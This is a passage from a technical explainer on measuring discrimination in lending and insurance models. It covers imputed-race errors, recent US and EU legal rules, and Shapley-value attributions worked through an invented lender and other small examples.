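If the errors are unrelated to the decision among people of the same group, then

$$\text{measured gap}=\text{true gap}\times\bigl[P(A\mid\text{labeled }A)-P(A\mid\text{labeled }B)\bigr].$$

Here the bracket is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It can be much smaller when one group is a small minority. If group B made up only 10% of applicants and 20% of labels were still wrong, most people labeled B would belong to group A. The bracket would fall to 0.28, and a true gap of 60 points would be measured as 17 points. An auditor therefore needs to know the group sizes as well as the error rate to judge how much the labels shrink the gap.

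### Errors that follow the address

Now suppose the auditor has no surnames and labels everyone in the north A and everyone in the south B. Again 20% of the labels are wrong, but the errors now depend on region rather than chance. The ten members of group B in the north, all approved, count as A, and the ten members of group A in the south, all refused, count as B. The measured approval rates are 100% for A and 0% for B, a gap of 100 points, which overstates the disparity.

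The attribution is also too large because label and district have become the same variable. Group gets −25 for a refused applicant, as it would under complete segregation. For the ten northerners in group B, the attribution has the wrong sign, +25 instead of −15.

The auditor could keep the probabilities instead of forcing each person into one group. Each northerner then counts as 0.8 of a member of group A and 0.2 of a member of group B, and each southerner the reverse. For this lender, the weighted approval rates are exactly 80% and 20%. But weighting works here only because group makes no difference to the decision once the district is known. Consider a second lender that approves everyone in group A and refuses everyone in group B, with the same 100 applicants:

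| How the auditor assigns group | Gap for the lender that decides by district | Gap for the lender that decides by group |
|---|---|---|
| True group | 60 points | 100 points |
| Labels with 20% random errors | 36 | 60 |
| Likelier group in the applicant's district | 100 | 60 |
| Probabilities from the district, as weights | 60 | 36 |

Weighting measures the gap correctly for redlining but misses almost two-thirds of it when the discrimination is open. A real estimate would also use the surname, which would make these errors smaller but not eliminate them.

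In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) investigated why estimated labels had exaggerated disparities in practice. They separated the bias from hard labels into several sources and showed when the result would be too high or too low, using simulations and public data on mortgage applications with location as the proxy for race. For the weighted estimate, they found a single source of bias, the covariance between the outcome and true group membership among people with the same proxies. That covariance is zero for the lender that decides by district, but 0.16 in each district for the lender that decides by group, which accounts for the missing 64 points.

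By contrast, *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) reports that the errors in BISG are often correlated with outcomes and generally make disparities look smaller. The two findings are compatible because hard labels can exaggerate a gap when the decision depends on the address, while probabilities understate it when race is linked to the decision in ways that name and address do not capture. An auditor should at least compute the gap both ways and treat a large difference between the results as a warning.

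### Correcting the estimates

McCartan and colleagues' correction, called BIRDiE, uses surnames to separate the influence of race from that of place. Suppose that people in the north with one surname have a 90% probability of belonging to group A, and those with another have a 50% probability. The second lender approves 90% of people with the first surname and 50% of those with the other. Approvals rise by 40 points when the probability rises by 40 points, which implies a 100-point gap between the groups within the district. The lender that decides by district approves everyone with either surname, which implies no gap within the district, so its 60-point gap must come from where the groups live.

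This reasoning assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, in the same place and with the same other recorded characteristics. The assumption fails if a loan officer reacts to an unfamiliar name. A model that never receives names can't react to them, but surnames may still be correlated with income or national origin within a racial category.

Even an unbiased estimate can look more precise than it is. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) explains that the usual standard errors treat the race probabilities as known, although they are estimated from census data. Because the Census Bureau does not disclose individual survey responses, the paper proposes approximating the missing uncertainty from what the bureau publishes. A wider margin of error does not remove bias, however. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*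 (Huang and Hooker, 2026), which relied on proxies for race to audit Illinois insurers, cites earlier work showing that such proxies distort the estimated disparity itself.

Another approach is to collect true labels and then deliberately add errors to protect people's privacy. In Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, a trusted third party holds the altered labels. The insurer sends it the claims data and transformed versions of the permitted inputs, and gets back a pricing model without seeing anyone's protected variable. Zhang and colleagues prove guarantees for their estimates whether or not the error rate is known.

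They aim to set prices, but the idea also suits an audit. If the third party flips 20% of the invented lender's labels at random, the auditor measures a gap of 36 points, divides by 0.6 and recovers 60. The auditor needs nearly four times as many applicants to estimate the gap as precisely as with true labels. Privacy noise is easier to correct than errors in estimated race because it is unrelated to the address. The same correction fails on the district labels, where dividing the 100-point gap by 0.6 would give an impossible 167 points.

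### What the law allowed in late 2026

US credit rules forbid creditors to ask about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex, with some exceptions. One exception, in the Federal Reserve's version of the rule (reproduced by LegalFix), allows a creditor to ask for the purpose of a self-test. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* created this exception in 2003 and kept the general ban for credit other than mortgages.

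According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5*, lenders must ask for the race, ethnicity and sex of applicants for certain home loans, and of the principal owners of businesses seeking certain small-business credit. KPMG (2026) reports that the bureau narrowed the small-business requirement this year. Lenders of car or student loans will usually have to run a self-test or rely on estimates of these characteristics.

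The April 2026 rule on disparate impact took effect on July 21. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) describes three major changes, none of which concerns the self-test exception. Lenders can still collect the data, but the rule gives them less reason to.

A 2021 Colorado statute, summarized in the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), prohibits insurers from using outside data or models that unfairly discriminate. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* (September 2023) would have required life insurers that use such data to estimate every applicant's race with BIFSG, then compare Hispanic, Black and Asian Pacific Islander applicants with White ones. Insurers would have had to run further tests if approval rates showed a statistically significant difference of at least five percentage points, or if premium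 rates showed a statistically significant difference and a group's rate was at least 5% above the average.

The further test compared each outside variable's weight in a regression with and without estimated race. Any change, even one due to chance, would have made the variable "unfairly discriminatory". Tschantz warned that this check could mislead. Errors in estimated race also make the five-point threshold inexact. If two groups are equal in size and 20% of people are randomly assigned to the wrong one, a true gap of up to 8.3 points would measure less than five. Errors related to address could push a true gap of less than five points over the threshold. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) also objected to the method's error rate.

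Colorado has not adopted the draft. In October 2025, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* excused life insurers from describing their tests in that year's reports but expected them to do so in later reports. The division reissued the bulletin on June 10, 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now covers life, auto and health insurers until the division adopts testing rules. Insurers must still meet their other duties to govern the use of outside data.

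New York lets each insurer choose its method. Its Department of Financial Services adopted Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 on July 11, 2024, which requires insurers to document a three-step assessment, according to Alston & Bird (2024). Willkie (2024) says insurers should use data they already have or "accepted statistical methodologies" to check whether outside data correlate with protected status. BISG might qualify as an accepted methodology, but so might a method with different errors, so two insurers could reach different answers about the same model.

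*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since late July, widened access to real data by adding Article 4a to the EU AI Act. The Act's exception for processing sensitive data to detect and correct bias previously applied only to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning those who develop them or have them developed. Article 4a extends it to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. The exception covers "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex.

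An organization may process these data only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would be inadequate. It must also secure the data, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The article permits this work but does not require the newly included organizations to do it. Providers of high-risk systems do have to look for bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the high-risk obligations for uses listed in Annex III now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026.

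The condition that no other party may receive or access the sensitive data especially affects outside auditors. It appears to rule out giving the auditor a file of applicants with their ethnic origin, and it may also conflict with having a third party hold the labels. The organization may instead have to run the auditor's attribution code internally and share only the averages.

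## Computing the attribution step by step

Once the auditor has a recorded or estimated value of the protected variable for each person, the conditional value function requires only averages of the model's outputs. Cohort Shapley computes these averages directly from the people in the data.

### The cohort Shapley procedure

The auditor starts with a table that has one row per person. Each row contains the person's predictors under study, including the protected variable, and the output that the model gave. The procedure has five steps:

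1. Choose the person, $t$, whose output needs explaining. This person must be in the table.
2. For each predictor, decide which values count as similar to the person's own. For group or district, "similar" simply means "equal".
3. For each subset $u$ of the predictors, form the cohort $C_t(u)$ of everyone who is similar to $t$ on every predictor in $u$, whether or not they are similar on the rest. The cohort for the empty subset is the whole table.
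4. Average the recorded outputs $\hat y_i$ in each cohort:
$$v_t(u)=\frac{1}{|C_t(u)|}\sum_{i\in C_t(u)}\hat y_i.$$
5. For each predictor, calculate how much the average changes when that predictor joins each subset of the others, and combine these differences with the Shapley formula.

Every cohort contains the person under study, $t$, so its average output is always defined. The attributions add up to the average output of the people who match $t$ on every predictor, minus the average output for the whole table. With many predictors, $t$ usually matches nobody else, so the first average is $t$'s own output.

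None of the steps requires running the model, so an outside auditor can work from a file of past decisions even if the firm keeps the model secret. The file can cover different people from those in the training data. Mase and colleagues cite work by Slack and coauthors on algorithms that treat real people unfairly but pass as fair because they behave well on the artificial people that KernelSHAP and similar methods create. Cohort Shapley prevents this kind of cheating because it creates no artificial people. However, the auditor has to trust the file, since a firm could leave out inconvenient records.

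### The invented lender in full

Take one of the 40 members of group B who live in the south, all of whom the lender refused. With approval coded as 1 and refusal as 0, the four cohorts are:

| What the auditor knows | Cohort | People | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All applicants | 100 | 0.5 |
| Group | Group B | 50 | 0.2 |
| District | The south | 50 | 0 |
| Group and district | Group B in the south | 40 | 0 |

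Averaging over the two orders gives:

$$\phi_{\text{group}}=\tfrac12(0.2-0.5)+\tfrac12(0-0)=-0.15,$$
$$\phi_{\text{district}}=\tfrac12(0-0.5)+\tfrac12(0-0.2)=-0.35.$$

Together they account for the full −0.50 between this applicant's output and the average. The same calculation for every kind of applicant gives:

| Applicant | Number | Output | Group | District | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
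| Group A, north | 40 | 1 | +0.15 | +0.35 | +0.50 |
| Group A, south | 10 | 0 | +0.15 | −0.65 | −0.50 |
| Group B, north | 10 | 1 | −0.15 | +0.65 | +0.50 |
| Group B, south | 40 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.35 | −0.50 |

District's attributions are largest for the 20 applicants whose decision was unusual for their group. Someone who knows only that an applicant belongs to group A expects approval, so learning that the applicant lives in the south lowers the estimate by 0.8 rather than 0.5.

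The attribution to group is +0.15 throughout group A and −0.15 throughout group B, a difference of 0.30. This is half of the 0.60 gap in approval rates. Writing out the attribution shows why:

$$\phi_{\text{group}}=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{group})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{group, district})-v(\text{district})\bigr].$$

District is the model's only input, so once the auditor knows it, group adds nothing and the second bracket is zero. The first bracket is the approval rate of the person's own group minus the overall rate. Subtracting the group variable's attribution in group B from its attribution in group A cancels the overall rate and leaves half the gap in approval rates, (0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.3. The other half goes to district, whose attribution averages +0.15 in group A and −0.15 in group B.

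An auditor who reported 0.30 as the disparity would therefore understate it by half. The fraction is one half only because there are two predictors. With $d$ predictors that include all the model's inputs, group comes first in $1/d$ of the orders, where it adds the full difference, and last in another $1/d$, where it adds nothing. In the remaining orders, the amount it adds depends on the other predictors.

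### One impossible combination

Mase and colleagues give a small example in which the unused variable has a nonzero attribution only because one combination of values never occurs. The model is $f=x_1-2x_2$, which ignores a third variable, $x_3$. All three variables are either 0 or 1, and the person under study has 0 on all three. If all eight combinations are equally common, $x_3$ is unrelated to the other variables and its attribution is zero.

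Now suppose that nobody can have $x_1=1$, $x_2=1$ and $x_3=0$ together, while the other seven combinations remain equally common. The cohort averages for the same person become:

| Known variables | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | −3/7 |
| $x_1$ | −1 |
| $x_2$ | 1/2 |
| $x_3$ | −1/3 |
| $x_1,x_2$ | 0 |
| $x_1,x_3$ | −1 |
| $x_2,x_3$ | 1/2 |
| All three | 0 |

There are six orders. In two of them $x_3$ comes first and raises the average from −3/7 to −1/3, which is a gain of 2/21. In the other four it comes after $x_1$, after $x_2$ or after both, and the table shows no change in any of these cases. Therefore

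$$\phi_3=\tfrac16\left(2\times\tfrac{2}{21}\right)=\tfrac{2}{63}\approx 0.03.$$

The other attributions are −139/252 for $x_1$ and 239/252 for $x_2$, and the three add up to 3/7.

The impossible combination would have had a below-average output of −1. Removing it raises the average output among people with $x_3=0$ from −1/2 to −1/3, while the average among people with $x_3=1$ stays at −1/2. Learning that $x_3=0$ therefore slightly raises the expected output, even though the model does not use $x_3$.

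The effect is four and a half times as large for someone with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=x_3=0$, whose attribution for $x_3$ is 1/7. Once the auditor knows that $x_1=1$, learning that $x_3=0$ reveals that $x_2$ is also 0, which raises the expected output from 1/3 to 1.

### Deciding who counts as similar

Exact matching works for group and district, but few applicants have the same income to the dollar. The auditor can count incomes as similar if they differ by less than a fixed amount or percentage, or if they fall into the same bin. When Mase and colleagues studied predictions of survival for 1,045 Titanic passengers, they required exact matches on sex and ticket class, but treated ages and fares as similar if they were within a tenth of the variable's range of each other.

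Bins make similarity consistent, whereas a rule that counts ages within five years as similar would match 30 with 34 and 34 with 38, but not 30 with 38. The drawback of bins is that two people of almost the same age can fall on opposite sides of a boundary. Mase and colleagues cite research on related statistical problems, which found that three groups can be enough to estimate a slope and that using more than five or ten adds little. The figure of five comes from work on linear relationships, so curved ones might need a few more.

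The width of the bins can change the result for an unused variable. The zero in the second bracket above depended on matching district exactly. If the auditor had instead recorded the whole city as one place, location would carry no information, and group would receive −0.30 for the refused southerner instead of −0.15. A milder version of this would occur if a lender's income cutoff fell in the middle of an income bin and most people above the cutoff belonged to group A. Group would then carry information about the decision even after the auditor had accounted for the income bin.

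Bins that are too narrow have the opposite effect. Suppose the auditor adds three more predictors to group and district, each recorded so precisely that it identifies the applicant. Any one of them determines the output, so group adds information only when it comes first, which happens in one-fifth of the orders. Its attribution shrinks from −0.15 to −0.06, although the lender's decisions are the same. An auditor should therefore repeat the calculation with wider and narrower bins before relying on the result.

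Narrow bins and long lists of predictors also produce small cohorts. If half of similar applicants are approved, their average has a standard error of 0.05 in a cohort of 100 and 0.22 in a cohort of five. The person's own output also makes up a fifth of the average in a cohort of five. Mase and colleagues accept that such averages may be unreliable, but consider them much better than a model's outputs for people who could not exist. Repeatedly reweighting the data gives bootstrap intervals, which show how uncertain the small cohorts make the attributions.

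Defining similarity is extra work for the auditor, and people can disagree about the definitions. But anyone can inspect them, one variable at a time. In a dispute about a loan or a criminal sentence, it helps to be able to say exactly whom the auditor compared the person with.

### The cost of using every subset

Each new predictor doubles the number of subsets. With $d$ predictors there are $2^d$ cohorts to average and $d\,2^{d-1}$ differences to combine:

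| Predictors | Cohort averages | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 80 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10,485,760 |

These numbers are for one person. An ordinary computer can easily handle ten predictors for thousands of people, but twenty would be difficult and fifty impossible.

The usual remedy is to average over a random sample of the orders. For the refused southerner, group adds −0.30 in half of the orders and 0 in the other half, so the amount it adds in a single random order has a standard deviation of 0.15. The average over 100 random orders has a standard error of 0.015, which falls to about 0.0015 with 10,000 orders. The accuracy depends on how much the differences vary, not on how many subsets exist. Mase and colleagues say that sampling would work badly if only a tiny fraction of the differences were large enough to matter, but they think this is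 unlikely and have not seen it happen.

Sampling can still be slow when there are very many variables. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, analyzed molecules described by 1,024 yes-or-no features. They scored each method by how well it put the most influential features first. Taking half a million samples took about 75 seconds per molecule and scored 0.15 on one of two tests, while their own approximation took half a second and scored 0.32.

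The approximation replaces cohort membership with a weight that changes gradually. A person who differs from $t$ on $k$ predictors has a weight of $(1-\alpha)^k$, where $\alpha$ increases from 0 to 1. Everyone therefore starts with a weight of 1, and the least similar people fade out first. At each value of $\alpha$, the method calculates how much each predictor contributes to the change in the weighted average, then adds up these contributions over all the steps. The computation per step grows in proportion to the number of people times the number of predictors, instead of doubling with each added predictor.

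For the southerner refused by the invented lender, the approximation gives about −0.165 to group and −0.335 to district, fairly close to the exact −0.15 and −0.35 and with the same total. Hama and colleagues argue that the approximation improves as the number of predictors grows. On physics data with 16 variables, it scored 9.7 against 10.2 for exact cohort Shapley. Methods score higher on this test when they move cohort averages more, which favors methods built on cohorts. When Hama and colleagues scored the methods by changing the model's inputs instead, KernelSHAP did about three times as well as either cohort method.

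Several papers from 2026 try to get more information from each subset. *ShaplEIG*, by Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026), fits a statistical model to the values computed so far, then picks the one subset that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the attributions. Choosing subsets this way is slow. *ShapleyOG*, by Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), cuts this overhead by a factor of up to 1,634 with similar accuracy. It outperforms simpler sampling when a single evaluation takes at least about a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough.

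Averaging a column of recorded outputs takes far less than a tenth of a second in most audits, so neither method is likely to help with cohort Shapley. They would be more useful if each subset required training a new model. One idea behind ShapleyOG is useful more widely, though. The Shapley value depends only on the difference between the value of each subset and the value of its complement, the set of all the other predictors. For the refused southerner,

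$$\phi_{\text{group}}=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{group})-v(\text{district})\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{group, district})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]=\tfrac12(0.2-0)+\tfrac12(0-0.5)=-0.15.$$

Sampling each subset together with its complement therefore makes sense. An auditor who samples orders can do this by using each random order both forward and backward. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) takes another simple approach, avoiding drawing the same subset twice.

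### Other ways to estimate the averages

Cohorts are only one way to estimate a conditional average. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, compare 24 algorithms and find that they differ in two main respects: how they treat the unknown variables, and how they keep the calculation manageable. An audit of an unused variable must treat them conditionally, but the auditor can choose among several estimators, each with its own assumptions:

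| Estimator | What it assumes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cohorts | The chosen definition of similarity is sensible | Recorded outputs |
| Normal distribution | All the variables follow a joint bell-shaped distribution | The model |
| Kernel weights | Nearby people are informative, with nearness measured by a formula | The model, in the original version |
| Learned generator | A second model can create realistic values for the unknown variables | The model |
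| Regression | A second model can predict the output from each subset | Recorded outputs |

Assuming a normal distribution is convenient because the conditional averages then have an exact formula. In their mortality study, Chen and colleagues used this formula to do the slow part of the calculation once for a linear model. Explaining the prediction for each additional person then took only a few matrix multiplications. However, the computation in the slow part still doubles with each added variable, and a normal distribution fits race poorly.

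Kernel methods give more weight to people who are closer to the person under study, and the auditor must choose how quickly the weight falls with distance. The original version combines the person's known values with other people's values for the rest, so it may run the model on combinations that nobody has. Hama and colleagues adapted it to use only recorded outputs. A good learned generator avoids most unrealistic combinations, but the auditor then has to explain a second opaque model.

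Regression is the closest alternative to cohorts. The auditor trains one model to predict the recorded output from group alone, another to predict it from district alone, and so on for each subset of variables. For the invented lender, these regressions would give exactly the cohort averages. With continuous variables, they can also use data from people who are not quite similar, which helps when cohorts are small. This approach used to be difficult because it required training $2^d$ models.

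Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid this training by using TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. It reads a table as context and predicts the missing column without further training, so one network works for every subset. TabPFN was the most accurate method in most of their tests. In the rest, it was only slightly less accurate than the best method and took a fraction of the time.

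The exceptions are relevant to an audit. Methods that assume normal data performed best when the simulated data were normal, but got notably worse when Olsen and Christensen changed the distribution. TabPFN also did slightly worse than tree-based regressions when the model under study was not smooth, which would include a rule that approves or refuses at a cutoff. The newer version of TabPFN they tested, 2.5, is available only for non-commercial use, so a consulting firm might not be able to use it.

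Estimators that use random numbers can also give different results between runs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reran a conditional estimator five times on diabetes data without changing the model. The most important variable differed between runs for 10.1% of cases with one neural network and 12.7% with another. Exact cohort Shapley gives the same result every time, and it seems the best first choice for an audit with ten or fewer predictors and a few thousand people. A regression estimator is then a reasonable check on the small cohorts.

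#### Why TreeSHAP cannot do this

TreeSHAP has two modes, and both give an unused variable an attribution of zero. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases use the interventional mode by default. An auditor might try TreeSHAP first because it is fast and popular, and many credit models consist of decision trees.

The other mode, called path-dependent, looks more promising because it tries to estimate a conditional average. Starting at the top of the tree, TreeSHAP follows the branch that matches the person wherever the tree splits on a known variable. Where the tree splits on an unknown variable, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by the share of the training data in each. The invented lender's rule is a tree with a single split, on district. If an auditor knows only that the applicant belongs to group B, TreeSHAP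 follows both branches with equal weight and returns 0.5. The average for group B is 0.2, but the tree doesn't contain the information needed to calculate it.

Training a new tree on the recorded decisions, with group added to the inputs, would not help. District predicts every decision perfectly, so the new tree would also split on district and stop. Before using a program, the auditor should check whether it estimates interventional or conditional values. The widely used package shap mainly estimates interventional values, while shapr offers several conditional estimators.

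### Averaging over groups and analyzing errors

The attributions so far are for individuals. Because of the additivity axiom, the auditor can average them over any set of people, such as the women in group B, and the averages will still add up to the difference they explain. However, an average can hide large differences between individuals. District's average attribution of −0.15 in group B combines −0.35 for the 40 southerners with +0.65 for the ten northerners.

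Averaging the attributions over everyone doesn't measure influence, because positive and negative values cancel. When cohorts come from exact matches or bins, every predictor's average is exactly zero. Mase and colleagues avoid this by squaring the difference between each cohort average and the overall average before applying the Shapley formula. For the invented lender, this gives every applicant an attribution of $\tfrac12(0.3^2)=0.045$ for group and 0.205 for district. These sum to 0.25, the variance of the decisions, and group's share is 18%, as in the earlier variance calculation. Squaring removes the sign, so the auditor still needs the unsquared attributions to see which group the association favors.

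The auditor can also replace the model's output with any other recorded quantity, because the procedure only averages a column of numbers. One useful choice is the residual, the actual outcome minus the predicted outcome. Additivity gives

$$\phi_j(y-\hat y)=\phi_j(y)-\phi_j(\hat y),$$

where $y$ is the actual outcome. This holds because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so it would fail if the auditor used cohort medians instead.

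Suppose the auditor knew which of the invented lender's applicants would have repaid, including those it refused. A real lender never learns this about applicants it refuses. Suppose also that 80% of northerners and 60% of southerners would have repaid, regardless of group. Approval counts as a prediction of repayment, so a false positive is an approved applicant who would not have repaid, and a false negative is a refused applicant who would have.

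| Quantity | Group A average | Group B average | Overall average | Attribution to group, for a member of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.15 |
| Repayment | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.03 |
| Residual | −0.04 | 0.44 | 0.20 | +0.12 |
| False negative | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.30 | +0.09 |
| False positive | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.10 | −0.03 |

Learning that an applicant belongs to group B should lower the auditor's estimate of repayment by 0.03 on average over the two orders, but it lowers the estimate of approval by 0.15. The difference, +0.12, means the lender underestimates members of group B more than it does applicants in general. This difference also equals the attribution for false negatives minus the attribution for false positives, because a residual is 1 for a false negative, −1 for a false positive and 0 for a correct decision.

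Which error harms the person depends on what the model predicts. If it predicts loan repayment, a false negative means that a creditworthy applicant is refused a loan. In a criminal risk score that predicts reoffending, a false positive harms the defendant.

The auditor must also decide whose errors to count. The table counts false negatives among all applicants, so a group can have more of them because more of its members would repay. The auditor can instead keep only the people with the relevant outcome and repeat the whole calculation, as Mase and colleagues also do. Among the 70 applicants who would have repaid, the lender refused 16% of group A and 75% of group B. Restricting the calculation to these applicants raises the attribution to group for a member of B from +0.09 to +0.16.

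## Choosing the predictors that accompany the protected variable

The attribution to group can change with the accompanying predictors, even when the lender and applicants stay the same. For a refused southerner in group B, group received −0.15 when district was the only other predictor. Suppose the auditor's file also contains a postcode, with one postcode for the whole north and another for the whole south. Postcode adds no information to district, but the three predictors have six possible orders instead of two. Group changes the estimate only in the two orders where it comes first, so its attribution shrinks to −0.10.

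Suppose instead that the file records each applicant's first language, and that everyone in group A speaks one language and everyone in group B another. Group and language then each receive a credit of −0.10. Their total, −0.20, is more than group received without the duplicate.

| Predictors under study | Group | District | Added variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group and district | −0.15 | −0.35 | |
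| With postcode, identical to district | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| With language, identical to group | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| With a coin toss | −0.15 | −0.35 | 0 |

The coin toss is unrelated to everything else, so learning its result doesn't change any average, except by chance in small cohorts. Postcode moves credit from group to location, while language moves it from location to group. An auditor who looked only at group's figure would miss this, because group receives −0.10 with either duplicate.

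### Why two audits of one model can disagree

Kumar and colleagues derive the general result. Take two predictors, $A$ and $B$. Write $\Delta(A)$ for what $A$ adds to the estimate on its own and $\Delta(A\mid B)$ for what it adds once the auditor knows $B$. With only these two predictors,

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\Delta(A)+\tfrac12\Delta(A\mid B),\qquad \phi_B=\tfrac12\Delta(B)+\tfrac12\Delta(B\mid A).$$

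Now add $C$, an exact copy of $B$. The attributions become

$$\phi_A=\tfrac13\Delta(A)+\tfrac23\Delta(A\mid B),\qquad \phi_B=\phi_C=\tfrac13\Delta(B)+\tfrac16\Delta(B\mid A).$$

The auditor now learns $A$ after $B$ or its copy in two-thirds of the orders instead of half. If $A$ is group and $B$ is district, then $\Delta(A)=-0.30$ and $\Delta(A\mid B)=0$, which gives the −0.10 in the table. More copies shrink group's measured influence further, as very narrow bins do. With $k$ measures of location, it is $-0.30/(k+1)$, so nine measures would leave only −0.03. A credit file could easily contain a postcode, a census tract, a school district and the distance to the nearest branch, any of which might reveal the district.

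Kumar and colleagues conclude that somebody has to decide which variables count, and that the decision can change the explanation. If $B$ is a sensitive variable and $C$ an ordinary one that matches it perfectly, two fairness audits of the same function will produce different numbers if they count different variables. No experiment can show which audit is right because, as Mase and colleagues point out, there are no known true attributions to compare with. They give the example of a candidate who loses an election by 10,000 votes. Blaming an issue that lost the candidate 11,000 votes seems reasonable if it was the only such issue, but not if there were ten.

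For the invented lender, however, the audits with and without postcode differ only in how often group comes first. The auditor can remove this difference by merging district and postcode into one predictor, location, and matching people on both at once. Group's attribution then returns to −0.15.

### A variable that only looks irrelevant

The coin toss was harmless because it was unrelated to every combination of the other variables. Checking a predictor against each variable separately is not enough. Suppose schools teach in group A's language in the north and group B's language in the south, and the file records whether each applicant speaks the language of the local schools. In the original table, 80 of the 100 applicants do, and the share is 80% in each group and each district. The approval rate is 50% both for those 80 applicants and for the other 20.

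An auditor who knows that an applicant belongs to group B and speaks the local school language can infer that the applicant lives in the south, even though the school-language variable seems unrelated to the decision, group or district. Adding this variable changes the attribution to group for the refused southerner from −0.15 to −0.183, and the school-language variable gets −0.033.

The effect is more worrying if each district has 25 applicants from each group. Both groups then have a 50% approval rate, and group gets zero when district is the only other predictor. If the school-language variable is added, group gets −0.083 for a refused southerner in group B. Group adds nothing when it comes first or last. The whole amount comes from the one order in which the auditor learns the school language, then group, then district.

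*cc-Shapley* describes a medical version of this problem. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Diabetes and carbohydrates both raise the reading, but the breakfast is unrelated to whether the patient has diabetes. Among patients with a high reading, however, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely because the carbohydrates could explain the result. Carbohydrates therefore receive a negative attribution, as if they protected against the disease. This is known as collider bias, and the data alone can't show whether it has occurred. The risk of this bias is a good reason to leave out of an audit any predictor that combines the protected variable with another one, unless the model uses that predictor.

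### The order in which the auditor learns the facts

The −0.15 for the refused southerner is the average of −0.30, the value if the auditor learns group first, and 0, the value if group comes last. An auditor may have reasons to prefer some orders to others.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, let the auditor choose the weights:

$$\phi_j^{(w)}=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\bigl[v(P_\pi(j)\cup\{j\})-v(P_\pi(j))\bigr].$$

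Here $\pi$ is an order, $P_\pi(j)$ contains the predictors that come before $j$ in that order, and the weights $w(\pi)$ add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. With unequal weights, the attributions violate the symmetry axiom but satisfy the other three, so they still add up to the right total.

One way to order the variables is to put causes before their effects. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Sex was one of the inputs, and its ordinary attribution was relatively small. When they put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight variables, sex received the largest attribution. Sex carries information about marital status, occupation and working hours, and this order credits that shared information to sex.

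#### A test on college admissions

An auditor looking for unfair treatment may want the opposite order, with some of the protected variable's effects before the variable itself. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, call a variable "resolving" if the protected characteristic influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. Their example is admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate overall because they applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, women's rate was slightly higher than men's. If we accept the choice of department as a resolving variable, the auditor should learn it before gender.

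Frye and colleagues tested this on two invented sets of applications, each recording gender, department and test score. In the fair set, 62% of men and 38% of women were admitted, and the gap arose only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In the unfair set, men at the university also recommended male applicants more often than female ones, in referrals that the data did not record. The admission rates were similar, at 64% and 36%. Frye and colleagues trained a network on each set and put department before gender when computing the attributions. Gender's attribution vanished in the fair set but not in the unfair one.

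To see why, suppose one department admits 70% of applicants and the other 30%, and that 80% of men apply to the easier one and 80% of women to the harder one. This gives the same admission rates of 62% for men and 38% for women. If we first learn that an applicant is a woman, her expected chance of admission falls by 12 points. If we already know her department, learning that she is a woman does not change the estimate, because each department admits men and women at the same rate.

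Frye and colleagues call this an "unambiguous test" of unfair discrimination, which goes too far. Suppose the unrecorded variable were a required course instead of a referral, and more men had taken it. The data and the attribution would be the same, but many people would consider the difference fair. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on observed data can determine, in general, whether a predictor discriminates through unjustified routes. Their proof relies on two causal stories that happen to produce identical data. A common assumption in causal inference rules out such coincidences, but Kilbertus and colleagues argue that they arise naturally when people design predictors.

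#### When the order misleads

Suppose a lender approves group A only in the northern district and group B only in the southern district, with 25 applicants from each group in each district. Every decision depends on group, yet both groups have a 50% approval rate. For a refused applicant, the ordinary Shapley value assigns −0.25 each to group and district. An auditor who puts group first in the ordering, as the root cause, assigns zero to group and −0.50 to district. Putting district first assigns the whole −0.50 to group.

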